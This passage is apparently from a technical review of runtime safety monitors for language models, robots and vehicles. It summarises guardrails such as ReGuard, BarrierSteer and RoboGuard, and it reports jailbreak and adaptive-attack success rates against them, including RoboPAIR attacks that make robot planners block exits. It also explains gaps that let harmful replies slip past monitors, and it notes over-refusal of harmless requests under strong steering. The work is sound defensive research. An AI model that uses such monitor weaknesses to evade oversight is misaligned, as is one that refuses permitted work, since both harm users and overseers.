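Verifying a monitor gains almost nothing if it shares a sensor with the system it checks. Engineers would do better to give the monitor its own sensor, even if the monitor is still a learned model. They also have to check for other shared dependencies, because a shared map, power supply or set of training images can cause the same problem.

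An activation probe is an extreme case because it depends on the same sensors, processor and internal values as the network it monitors, so a camera fault that misleads the network may also mislead the probe. Probes are still worth using because they can catch many errors with little computation, but an engineer cannot count one as the independent half of a divided safety requirement.

The same weakness affects some self-checks. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes an EU rule under which a car that has brought itself to a minimal risk condition may leave it only after the driving system or a human operator confirms that the cause is gone. If the driving system misjudged the situation, it may well confirm its own mistake, whereas an operator at least judges the situation separately, even if using the same cameras.

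Verification must also cover the monitor's false alarms, because a monitor that can brake a car creates a hazard if it brakes unnecessarily.

### Should evidence from operation count for more?

Some researchers think certification gives too little weight to what happens at runtime. Rushby argued in *Runtime Certification* (2008) that when systems change after approval, monitors should carry out part of the certification by checking the assumptions of the safety case during operation. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* similarly argues that periodic certification cannot track how software updates change a car's behaviour.

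Tests before release also can't show that failure rates are very low. Operation supplies far more data, from real roads and real users. On this view, an authority that ignores operating data is ignoring the best evidence it will ever have, and requiring a fully verified monitor may keep a useful learned one out of service.

People bear the risk while operating evidence accumulates. Suppose a regulator lets a small fleet drive for 100,000 hours and nobody suffers a serious injury. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 injuries per 100,000 hours. The regulator should therefore be prepared for up to about three injuries if it allows another 100,000 hours, or 30 if it allows a million hours at once. Operating evidence can support a gradual expansion, with each stage limited by the results of earlier ones, but it can't justify the first stage. The first stage requires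 an argument made in advance, and the monitor's independence is one of the few strong arguments available.

The UN rules require manufacturers both to have a safety case before approval and to keep testing it against events on the road. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and cautions against treating them as final validation of the technology. Giving operating data more weight within such a framework seems reasonable, provided that the count of failures does not come from the monitor itself. A monitor logs only the dangers it detects, so a count based on its log would omit those it missed and could make the system look safer than it is.

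Carmakers can compare that log with crash reports and police citations, but chat services have no such outside record. Until developers or health researchers collect one with users' consent, a regulator who wanted to credit a chat monitor for its operating record would have very little to examine.

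## Applying control and robotics methods to language models

Engineers who build vehicles and robots can define the states a machine must avoid, calculate whether it can still avoid them, and override it in time. Several research groups have tried to apply this approach to language models. They borrow some or all of control engineering's vocabulary, its pairing of a monitor with a fallback, its algorithms for deciding when to intervene, and its mathematical guarantees. A good analogy is enough to borrow the vocabulary, but the guarantees require a model of how the system behaves and a definition of harm that a computer can evaluate.

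### A conversation as a trajectory

Ramnauth and colleagues treat a conversation as a trajectory, like a robot's path across a room. At turn *t* the system is in a state *s*ₜ, which covers the dialogue so far and anything else that affects what happens next. The model takes an action *a*ₜ, usually a reply, and the next state is

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *ξ*ₜ)

where *ξ*ₜ stands for whatever the system cannot predict, such as the user's reaction. An action is admissible if the next state lies in the safe set for every possible *ξ*ₜ. A conversation that starts in the safe set never leaves it as long as the system takes only admissible actions.

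On this view, classifying single replies is not enough. A classifier only labels replies, so something else has to block the bad ones. Replies that are acceptable one at a time can also lead to a bad outcome. In one example from Ramnauth and colleagues, a user writes, "I don't think anyone would care if I disappeared", and the model suggests getting some rest and thinking about it again tomorrow. The reply is kind and contains nothing dangerous, so a classifier would pass it. But the user may answer that they have already decided, and by then it is much harder to help. As a possible extension of their system, Ramnauth and colleagues suggest that a second model could simulate the user's likely answers, so that the system could reject replies that often lead to such a point.

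The argument shows that a monitor must use context and predict consequences, but it doesn't rule out classifiers. A classifier would also enforce the safe set if it read the whole conversation, predicted where a reply would lead, and blocked unsafe replies before the user saw them. Anthropic's exchange classifier already reads the conversation along with the reply, but it predicts harmful content rather than effects on the user.

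The definition of an admissible action is also very strict if taken literally. A user can get worse whatever the model writes, so if the safe set includes the user's condition, there may be no admissible reply. Admissible replies do exist if the safe set covers only the model's behaviour, but then staying in the set does not mean the user is safe. Mobileye's driving rules avoid a similar problem by assuming limits on what other drivers do, but nobody has a comparable limit for what a person in distress may feel or write next.

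### An observer that checks each reply

In the Grounded Observer, a system built by Ramnauth and colleagues, a base model proposes a reply and an observer checks it before the user sees it. The observer turns the conversation and the proposed reply into features, such as scores for the user's frustration and the reply's empathy, and then applies a set of rules to them. Each rule has its own tolerance, so the designer can enforce a ban on harmful content more strictly than a preference for short replies.

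One rule requires empathy when the user is frustrated. In the worked example, the frustration score is 0.82, high enough to activate the rule, so a reply must score at least 0.50 for empathy. The proposed reply scores 0.21, which is 0.29 too low, and another reply scores 0.47, which is 0.03 too low. With a tolerance of 0.05, the observer rejects the first reply and accepts the second, perhaps adding a note that the model should acknowledge the frustration more next time. With a tolerance of 0.01, it rejects both.

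When the observer rejects a reply, the model receives the reason and tries again. If the model keeps failing, the observer can send a prepared fallback reply. The observer can also reject a reply that passes every rule if its scores for that reply are very uncertain.

This gives a conversational rule a graded score like those from signal temporal logic, in which the first reply would have a robustness of −0.29. An error of 0.1 in the empathy score would be enough to hide the difference between 0.47 and 0.50, and if the frustration score comes out too low, the rule does not apply. A reply might also get a high empathy score by using sympathetic phrases that don't help the user.

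### Small talk, therapy at home and a school

The group has used the observer in three settings. The first was small talk. Language models told to chat casually kept drifting back to facts and offers of help, even with a carefully written prompt, so the observer checked each reply for brevity, tone, specificity and relevance to the conversation. When the researchers put the system in a robot, people sometimes thought it was pausing to think when it was rewriting a reply.

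The second was a robot that helped adults with autism practise small talk at home, without a researcher present. Each participant chose a daily time window for training. A camera counted the people in the room, and an audio classifier distinguished live conversation from a television or a phone call. If several people were there and seemed to be talking, the robot skipped the session. Ramnauth and colleagues found that the most important safety behaviour was often to do nothing. A monitor that only scores replies cannot detect whether it is a good time to start talking.

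For the third, a robot spent a month in a public school's de-escalation room, where staff take kindergarten to fifth-grade students who are too upset to stay in class. It could chat, lead breathing exercises, or draw and tell stories with the child. Each activity had its own observer, and a higher-level observer decided when to start, stop or change activities. For example, it could switch from conversation to breathing exercises if a child became fixated on one topic. The robot sometimes had to interrupt a child, which a general rule about politeness would have forbidden. Because the researchers had written most of the content as templates, the observers mainly controlled timing.

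Ramnauth and colleagues (2026) give no outcome figures for these deployments, which they present as existence proofs. The deployments show that the design can run in homes and schools, but not that it helped children calm down sooner. They also say that the framework provides no absolute formal guarantee, because the system estimates people's states imperfectly and social norms are hard to turn into rules.

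The vocabulary and architecture therefore carried over, but the guarantee did not. The architecture was useful in ways that a filter on replies would not have been.

### Learning when recovery is still possible

Pandya and colleagues also carried over an algorithm. Their guardrail, ReGuard, protects agents, which are language models that take actions such as steering a vehicle or buying goods. It learns when to step in and what to do instead.

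They begin with a margin *ℓ*, which measures how far the world is from failure. In driving, it is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle or track edge. In shopping, it is the budget minus the cost of the cart. The safety value function is then

*V*(*z*) = max over *π* of [ min over *t* of *ℓ*(*s*ₜ) ]

where *z* is the agent's internal representation of its situation, *π* is any way of acting from now on, and *s*ₜ is the true state at time *t*. In words, *V* is the closest the system will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable.

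If a car is heading for an obstacle and the best available steering would clear it by 0.8 m, the value is 0.8. If the car goes straight for another half-second, even the sharpest turn will clip the obstacle by 0.3 m, so the value drops to −0.3 while the car is still several metres away. ReGuard scores each action by taking the lower of the margin right after the action and the best value still achievable from there. Going straight scores −0.3, so ReGuard blocks it and takes the action with the highest score.

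The monitor and the fallback both use the same score. For a simple mechanical system, engineers can calculate this score on a grid of states. Pandya and colleagues instead trained a small language model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, to estimate it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. The model received only a written description of the scene. Training for the driving task took 66 hours on one graphics card.

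In that task, the model steered a simulated car left, right or straight ahead past two round obstacles. The table compares ReGuard with other ways of choosing every action.

| Who chooses the actions | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter that knows the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
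| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the filter that had access to the true state, which is a good result for a small model working from text. The model in the second row learned from one action at a time and used no control theory itself, but its labels came from a filter that had already computed the consequences. When the labels came from a language model's opinion instead, the success rate was nearly halved. Whether the labels account for consequences seems to matter more than the kind of model trained on them. The GPT results do not show how current models would perform, since both models are at least a generation old and GPT-5 had little chance to reason.

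ReGuard was much weaker at detecting when it could no longer recover. Pandya and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 0.99 and a true-negative rate of 0.56, where "positive" means safe. ReGuard therefore raised a false alarm for about 1% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but detected only 56% of those from which it could not, so it overestimated its ability to recover. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.99. That score looks better because it measures agreement with the true-state filter about whether the best possible driver could stay safe, whereas a guardrail needs to predict whether its own fallback could.

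### Why stopping looked safe

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a stop-only guardrail modelled on Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for chat. They trained the guardrail to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The simulation ended whenever the guardrail raised an alarm, so no crash could follow in that run. The stop-only guardrail therefore had the lowest failure rate, but no more cars reached the goal with it than with the unprotected models.

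A real car keeps moving after its software refuses to continue. The simulated car travelled at 10 m/s and covered 5 m between decisions, so an alarm about the next action came when the obstacle was at most 5 m away. The simulated car had no brakes, but a car braking at 6 m/s² from the moment of the alarm would need 8.3 m to stop and would hit an obstacle 5 m away at 6.3 m/s.

Pandya and colleagues gave this monitor a proper fallback, the model that had learned to copy the true-state filter. That model reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it steered throughout, but as a fallback it barely improved the success rate because the monitor triggered it too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with each of the three driving models it protected, although it was trained only once. If a chat service adds a crisis response to an existing classifier that reacts only to explicit statements, that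 response could also come too late.

### A shopping cart and a back-seat driver

In the shopping task, an agent could remove at most five items from an online cart before checkout and had to get the total under $50. Pandya and colleagues report success rates of 87.5% for both ReGuard and GPT-4o (seven of eight starting carts) and 50% to 62.5% for unmodified Llama models (four or five carts). With only eight carts, the true rate for ReGuard or GPT-4o could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to almost 100%. The tie suggests that a general model may need no special safety training for a task as familiar as online shopping.

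In the third setting, the guardrail could only give advice. Another language model simulated a human driver, who could follow or ignore the advice. One version of the driver had no particular personality, and another followed advice only if it sounded urgent.

| Simulated driver | Success without advice | Success with ReGuard | Share of steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular personality | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
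| Responds only to urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

The prompt already told ReGuard the correct steering action, so the experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver rather than to work out what to do. For the driver who responded to urgency, it learned to stress the danger and write its advice in capitals. The simulated driver kept responding however often the urgent advice came, but a real driver who received it on most steps would probably start to ignore it.

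ReGuard shows that an algorithm from control theory can work when a language model reads about the world in text. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for the learned guardrail, but suggest that engineers could add one with conformal methods. They also acknowledge that training requires a simulator that reliably shows when something has gone wrong. A driving simulator can measure the distance to an obstacle, but a simulator for distress would have to predict how a person responds to each reply, and the guardrail would learn any mistakes in those predictions.

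### Rules and probabilities for agents

An agent's actions are easier to check than a conversation because each action is a separate command that software can inspect before it runs. Ramnauth and colleagues mention two systems that do this. GuardAgent turns written safety requirements into code that checks an agent's planned actions, and VeriGuard verifies a policy and then checks each action against it. Ramnauth and colleagues consider such checks stronger than filtering text, but point out that someone has to write precise specifications.

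AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun published in 2025, is a small language for writing rules that are checked when an AI agent acts. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, the trigger might be that the agent is about to delete a file, the condition that the file lies outside the project folder, and the response to ask the user first. The researchers tested it on agents that run code, simulated household robots and automated driving. The runtime verification community has used this method since the early 2000s, and it carries over to language model agents almost unchanged. A modest guarantee carries over too. If every action passes through the check and the software evaluates the condition correctly, the agent cannot break the rule, though it can still do harm that no rule covers.

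ProbGuard, a related system, estimates the risk of an unsafe outcome before the agent breaks a rule. It groups an agent's recorded situations into a limited number of states and counts how often each state follows another. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. ProbGuard then calculates the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold.

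Take a household robot with a pan on a lit stove. Suppose that in past runs it turned the stove off at the next step 70% of the time, stayed beside it 20% of the time, and left the kitchen 10% of the time. After leaving, it came back 40% of the time and otherwise left the stove burning. If *p* is the risk while the robot is at the stove and *q* the risk after it has left, then

*p* = 0.2*p* + 0.1*q* and *q* = 0.6 + 0.4*p*

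which gives a *p* of about 8% and a *q* of about 63%. With a threshold of 30%, the alarm sounds as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, when it can still go back.

The developers tested ProbGuard on simulated household robots and automated driving. The calculation is standard, so the algorithm is easy to apply to any agent whose situations fall into recognisable states. But the probabilities describe the agent as it behaved in the recorded runs, so an update to the underlying model could make them wrong. Neither set of tests included conversations with people in distress, where misjudging the user's mood would assign the user to the wrong state in the chain.

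### Steering a model's internal values

A third group of methods treats the language model itself as the moving system. Its internal values change with every token it writes, tracing a path. If some regions of possible values lead to harmful text, a filter could steer the path away from them before the text appears.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, look for the backward reachable tube, control engineers' term for the set of all states that lead to failure if nobody intervenes. They define failure with an existing classifier of offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets. A text's margin is 0.5 − *c*, where *c* is the classifier's probability that the text is offensive, and a margin of zero or less counts as failure. They train a network to predict the lowest margin a reply will reach, using the language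 model's internal values partway through the reply.

On Llama 2 7B, the monitor detected 98% of the replies that would turn out offensive, with a false alarm rate of 25%. A simpler version, trained only on how each reply ended, detected 96% with a false alarm rate of 16%. Llama 2 produced offensive text for 14% of the prompts in one test set. At that rate, about two in five of the first monitor's alarms would be genuine. The share would be far lower in ordinary use.

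The first monitor raised its alarms, on average, between the 7th and the 12th token of a reply, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal describe this as a warning of 7 to 10 tokens, but the position of an alarm does not show how many tokens later the offensive word would come. Their analysis also assumes that the model always picks the most likely next token. Chat systems usually choose with some randomness, so the same internal values can lead to different replies.

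When the predicted margin is too low, the filter tries small random changes to the model's internal values and keeps the one with the best prediction. On prompts that would otherwise have produced offensive text, this made between 54% and 85% of replies inoffensive, depending on the model. In one case, when a user asked for advice on hurting themselves, the unsteered model gave some, while the steered model asked why they wanted to do it. In another, the steered model avoided describing sexual violence, but its reply, which the classifier accepted, made no sense: it asked how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

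In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply the control barrier condition, the rule that slowed the car in front of the wall, to a language model's internal values. They train a network *b* that should be positive for values recorded during safe replies and negative for those recorded during unsafe ones. When *b* is negative, a filter changes the model's next step as little as possible while ensuring that the step raises *b* by at least *α* times its distance below zero. Suppose *b* is −0.5 and the model's next step would lower it by 0.1. With *α* at 0.01, the step must instead raise *b* by 0.005, so the correction must add 0.105. With *α* at 1, the correction must add 0.6, which would bring *b* back to zero in one step. The calculation takes 2.4 milliseconds for each token it corrects.

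The table shows how often attacks obtained harmful replies. The researchers had used the nine standard attack methods in training, though with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack was new and adjusted to the defence.

| Model | Standard attacks, unprotected | Standard attacks, with BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, unprotected | Adaptive attack, with BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
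| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

Stronger steering stopped more attacks but made the model less useful. On Qwen2, raising *α* from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 3%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 29% to 77% and the score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%. Tran and colleagues' claim that the default setting preserves the models' usefulness is broadly true of three of the models, but Qwen2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 25% to 13%. The score was also 13% at the weakest setting, so the strength of the steering does not explain the loss.

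In both projects, the algorithm transferred to real language models and reduced the harm the researchers measured. It is less clear what its mathematics guarantees.

### What the proofs cover

Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the barrier condition for the learned network *b* if the model's internal values change smoothly enough for a one-step approximation. They state that this guarantee applies to the internal values, not the text, and depends on *b* capturing what people mean by unsafe. The adaptive attack still obtained harmful replies from the protected Gemma model about half the time, although the theorem also holds for that model. Either the network classified harmful states as safe, or the corrections were too small to change what the model wrote.

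Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove something stronger about a simpler system. An ordinary barrier filter lets a toxicity score come as close to its limit as it likes, as long as it does not cross. Their filter keeps a fixed clearance *ε*. If *h* is the distance between the score and the limit, they use a barrier Lyapunov function,

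*V* = log( *h* / (*h* − *ε*) )

which grows without bound as *h* falls towards *ε*. (This *V* is a penalty, unlike ReGuard's value function, so low values are good.) With *ε* at 0.1, *V* is 0.22 when *h* is 0.5, 0.69 when *h* is 0.2 and 2.4 when *h* is 0.11. A filter that keeps *V* finite therefore keeps *h* above 0.1. Singh and colleagues prove that theirs does so, and that it also pushes *h* back up towards a chosen comfortable level when it has fallen below it.

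The proof applies to an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whose values change continuously. The filter alters the first token's internal values, with no limit on how strongly. The proof also requires the conversation to start in a suitable state and stay in a region where the filter has some influence on the score. Singh and colleagues make no claims about real models, which compute in separate steps and choose their words partly at random.

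The paper's simulation of two tokens moving on a circle did not fully match the proof. In 150 undisturbed trials, the score never crossed the limit, but two trials (1.3%) came closer to it than the guaranteed minimum distance. A likely reason is that the simulated filter acted at intervals, whereas the proof assumes that it acts continuously. The new filter's typical closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter, but it used 56 times as much control effort. This method carries over the strongest guarantee of those in this section but is the furthest from a working chat system.

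Singh and colleagues also consider classifiers that are not smooth enough for their mathematics. Engineers can then run the filter on a smooth copy of the classifier. If the copy's score never differs from the original's by more than 0.04, a clearance of 0.1 on the copy ensures a clearance of at least 0.06 on the original. Robot engineers make a similar allowance for a camera's error in measuring distance. But this allowance covers only the difference between the two classifiers. To extend it to actual harm, engineers would have to show that the original classifier's error never exceeds a known amount, and they have no instrument to check the classifier against.

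A classifier trained on offensive tweets would probably give a low score to a calm, polite reply that recommended a dangerous dose. A filter built on that classifier could therefore keep the reply inside its safe set at every token, and the filter's proof would still hold.

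## Applying language-model methods to robots and vehicles

Vehicles and robots can measure distance and force, but their software often lacks the general knowledge needed to interpret a scene. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from Tesla cars. Autopilot disengaged because of unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck, and cars braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. In both cases the camera network had arguably identified the object correctly. Elhafsi and colleagues use the term "semantic anomalies" for familiar things that appear in a combination that misleads the machine. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images or low confidence can easily miss these anomalies because each object looks normal on its own.

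### Asking a language model whether a scene is odd

The monitor uses a language model's general knowledge without retraining. Twice a second, an object detector lists the objects in the camera image and their locations, such as "a car on the road". The monitor then prompts the model to answer four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it could influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The prompt includes the example of a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon, which a car might mistake for a green light.

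In a driving simulator, the language-model monitor caught 46 of 50 anomalies (92%), which included billboards, trucks carrying traffic lights, and an elephant. A Mahalanobis-distance monitor caught 48% and a monitor of the object detector's uncertainty caught 30%, both with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate on normal drives. But the language-model monitor also raised an alarm on 22% of frames without an anomaly, or about one false alarm every 2.3 seconds. The scoring favoured it, because a single alarm at any time during a sighting counted as a detection, while false alarms were counted frame by frame.

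Most of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. With a correct list of objects, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate fell to 8%, which is still one false alarm every six seconds. In two cases, changing only the order of the list reversed the model's answer.

The language model missed most ordinary perception errors. In normal scenes, it flagged 9% of the frames in which the object detector was wrong and 42% of those in which the detector was right. The uncertainty monitor caught 80% of these errors but had a false alarm rate of 46%. A car would therefore need both kinds of monitor.

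Elhafsi and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. They added objects that might confuse it, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of the scenes that people considered confusing and 16% of those with a harmless extra object. However, its alarms did not predict whether the robot would fail. In the confusing scenes, it flagged 83% of the failed runs and 90% of the successful ones. Guérin and colleagues likewise found that unfamiliar images did not reliably predict wrong answers in vision networks.

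A newer monitor, described in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), checks whether a car's actions suit the scene. It gives a vision-language model a video that stops before the outcome, asks what the car should do next, and compares the answer with the car's actual motion. On 235 artificially generated clips, it detected 77% of inappropriate actions, with a false alarm rate of 12%. A model that judged the video in a single step detected 54%, with a false alarm rate of 7%. The monitor can raise an alarm only after the car has begun to act, because the comparison requires the car's actual motion. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) applies a similar check to driving models that generate explanations, comparing the stated reasoning with the planned path.

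### A fast detector and a slow one

A large language model may take several seconds to answer, which is too long for a moving vehicle. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between a fast detector that acts at once and a slow model that selects the next action.

The fast detector uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Engineers first store the lists for scenes that the robot has handled safely. At runtime, the detector compares the current scene's list *e* with each stored list *e*ᵢ by their cosine similarity,

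*e* · *e*ᵢ / (|*e*| |*e*ᵢ|)

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. In the simplest version, the closest match determines the score. Suppose that 95% of safe scenes have a closest match of at least 0.90 among the others. The detector then raises an alarm for a scene whose closest match is only 0.82. It needs no recorded failures.

An alarm starts the slow model, which determines whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the planner has to keep the fallbacks available. A delivery drone might have one plan for landing in a parking lot and another for landing in a field, and both plans begin with the same movements. After an alarm, the drone follows those shared movements, which usually slow it down, until the slow model's output arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone can still reach whichever landing area the slow model selects if a safe plan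 existed at the start, the drone moves as predicted, and the output arrives within the time allowed.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen area every time. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a fallback only after the danger was confirmed succeeded in 15%. These figures do not measure how well the language model chose. In a separate test on written scenes, GPT-4 recognised 89% of dangerous anomalies and called for a fallback in 10% of harmless ones. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average when the researchers timed it for a real drone. The guarantee holds only if the designer allows enough time for the model to answer.

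The fast detector has a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. On simulated driving scenes, a small embedding model caught 69% of anomalies and a larger, slower one caught 95%, both with a false alarm rate of 5%. Both were given correct lists of objects. A detector that used the camera images directly caught 86% at the same false alarm rate. When the stored scenes left out the routes with anomalies, its false alarm rate rose to 57% because it reacted to harmless differences in scenery.

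*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system designed to shorten the wait after an alarm by doing the slow work beforehand. During normal flight, the system queries large models for possible landing places and for kinds of danger to avoid, such as high temperature or people nearby. After an alarm, it only has to compare descriptions of the surroundings with that list and plan a route. With this method, a walking robot could treat a ladder as safe and a person on a ladder as a hazard, without having recorded an accident.

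An embedding model that worked well on one machine did not always work well on another. A Voyage AI model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe scenes and its accuracy on unsafe scenes) of 97% for boats but 73% for the walking robot. Qwen2 had 72% for boats and 90% for the walking robot.

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) instead compressed a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model until it could check a scene in about half a second, roughly 50 times faster than before. A different compression method reduced the detection rate to 10.6%. *LSRE* (2025) aims to transfer a large model's judgement to a much faster monitor.

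The table shows how far a drone flying at 2.5 m/s, the average speed in Sinha and colleagues' simulation, would travel during each delay.

| Step | Study | Average delay | Distance at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare surroundings with prepared dangers | Ganai and colleagues | 0.011 s | 3 cm |
| Small embedding model | Sinha and colleagues | 0.028 s | 7 cm |
| Larger embedding model | Sinha and colleagues | 0.32 s | 0.8 m |
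| Compressed vision-language model | Runwal and colleagues | 0.5 s | 1.3 m |
| Plan a route to a prepared landing place | Ganai and colleagues | 1.28 s | 3.2 m |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | Sinha and colleagues | 3.1 s | 7.8 m |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | Sinha and colleagues | 18.9 s | 47 m |

The delays were measured on different computers, and current models may be faster. Still, the gap between the top and bottom rows is so large that a vehicle needs a safe way to wait. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* also describes lighter monitors that don't use large models. One, RC-NF, learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and objects normally move, and gives a warning in under 0.1 seconds.

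### Activation probes, from false statements to failed grasps

Researchers first trained activation probes on the internal values of language models to separate true statements from invented ones, and roboticists later used them to predict failures. *SAFE* adapted the method to vision-language-action models and compared it with other ways of detecting a language model's errors.

The simplest alternative needs no training and works for robot models that produce movements as tokens. It uses the probability *p* that the model gave to each token it chose. The score −log *p* is 0.7 for a token with a 50% probability and 4.6 for one with 1%, so high scores indicate uncertainty. The score predicted failure poorly. On new tasks, its best version reached an average AUROC of 0.62 across two robot models, while SAFE's trained probes reached 0.77 and 0.78 on the same two. The score cannot be used for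 π0, because π0 produces continuous movements instead of tokens.

Another method samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree. A language model's answers agree if they mean the same thing. To apply the method to robots, SAFE instead measured how far apart the planned movements were. This worked better than token probabilities in most tests, but it required sampling ten plans at every step.

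SAFE therefore copied the procedure of training a small classifier on internal values but replaced nearly everything the classifier learns from. The labels recorded whether a robot had completed its task instead of whether a sentence was true. The score had to develop over a whole run, and the threshold had to change with time, because a score that is normal late in a run may be alarming near the start. Each robot model also needed its own classifier, because each weight belongs to one activation in one layer of one network and can't be copied to another. Podolinsky and colleagues, for example, read layer 18 of π0.5 and layer 16 of GR00T.

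Bhardwaj and colleagues took their progress probe from related research on how neural networks work. Many researchers in that field think a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, so a weighted sum of those activations can recover it. Other researchers had already used such sums to read the gripper's position and the stage of a task from robot models. Bhardwaj and colleagues used one to estimate how much of the task remained.

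SAFE also tested how well different monitors transfer to new tasks within one robot model. It trained each monitor on three of six simulated tasks and tested it on the other three, in all 20 possible combinations. The AUROC of SAFE's simpler probe fell only from 0.930, when trained on all six tasks, to 0.896. A monitor that scored how unfamiliar the same internal values were fell from 0.904 to 0.634, probably because everything about a new task looks unfamiliar. Learning from failures therefore made the probe easier to reuse, but it required recording and labeling those failures first. SAFE leaves open whether a probe would still work on a different robot body, or after moving from simulation to a real robot.

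### Written rules for a robot that takes instructions

Some robots use a language model as a planner, which turns a user's request into commands such as "go to region 2". An attacker can make such a robot block an emergency exit by using the same tricks that make a chatbot give forbidden answers. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail for these robots. The researchers gave it three rules in ordinary language: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

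A separate language model turns these rules into precise ones for the robot's surroundings. It receives the rules, a list of the robot's commands, and a map of the places and objects the robot has found. If a person is standing in region 3, it might write "never go to region 3" in temporal logic. This model never receives the user's request, so an attacker cannot prompt it directly. Ordinary software then checks the planner's commands one by one against the precise rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the software replaces the plan with one that does not.

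Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, each worded in ten ways, in three simulated environments. The program RoboPAIR automatically searches for wording that gets past a robot's safeguards.

| Attack | Succeeded without RoboGuard | Succeeded with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
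| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unprotected robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to its internal rules and map as well | – | 5.2% |

RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the RoboPAIR attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. By the rule of three, the attack's true success rate against RoboGuard could still be about 9%, and possibly higher, because the 35 requests were variations on seven behaviours.

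The researchers prove that the final check always enforces the precise rules, so the remaining failures come from rules that the language model omitted or wrote badly. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. Letting the model reason step by step reduced the success rate of attacks in one environment from 12.8% to 4.3%. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, so it cannot protect a person whom the robot's camera misses.

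A plan that obeys every rule can still lead to a dangerous movement. "Put the box on the shelf" is a harmless command, but the robot's arm may swing too fast or too close to someone. *MANIGUARD*, the more recent benchmark, checks simulated movements instead of plans, and it found that some successful runs broke safety rules. Robots therefore need one guardrail for their instructions and another for their motion.

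Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, use a language model to set limits on motion. In their lane-keeping simulation, the model slowly turns a user's instructions into a safe set, while a fast controller keeps the expected probability of staying inside that set above a chosen level. The guarantee covers whatever set the language model writes, so if the model makes the lane 20 cm too wide, the controller will protect the wrong boundary. Ferrando proposes discarding a language model's suggestions when nobody can verify them and returning to conventional monitoring.

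### Can a chat cascade work on a warehouse arm?

Suppose a company wants to reuse its chat cascade to detect hazards, such as a leaking bottle of bleach, on a robot arm that sorts packages from a conveyor belt. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except the 5.5%, which comes from Anthropic's cascade.

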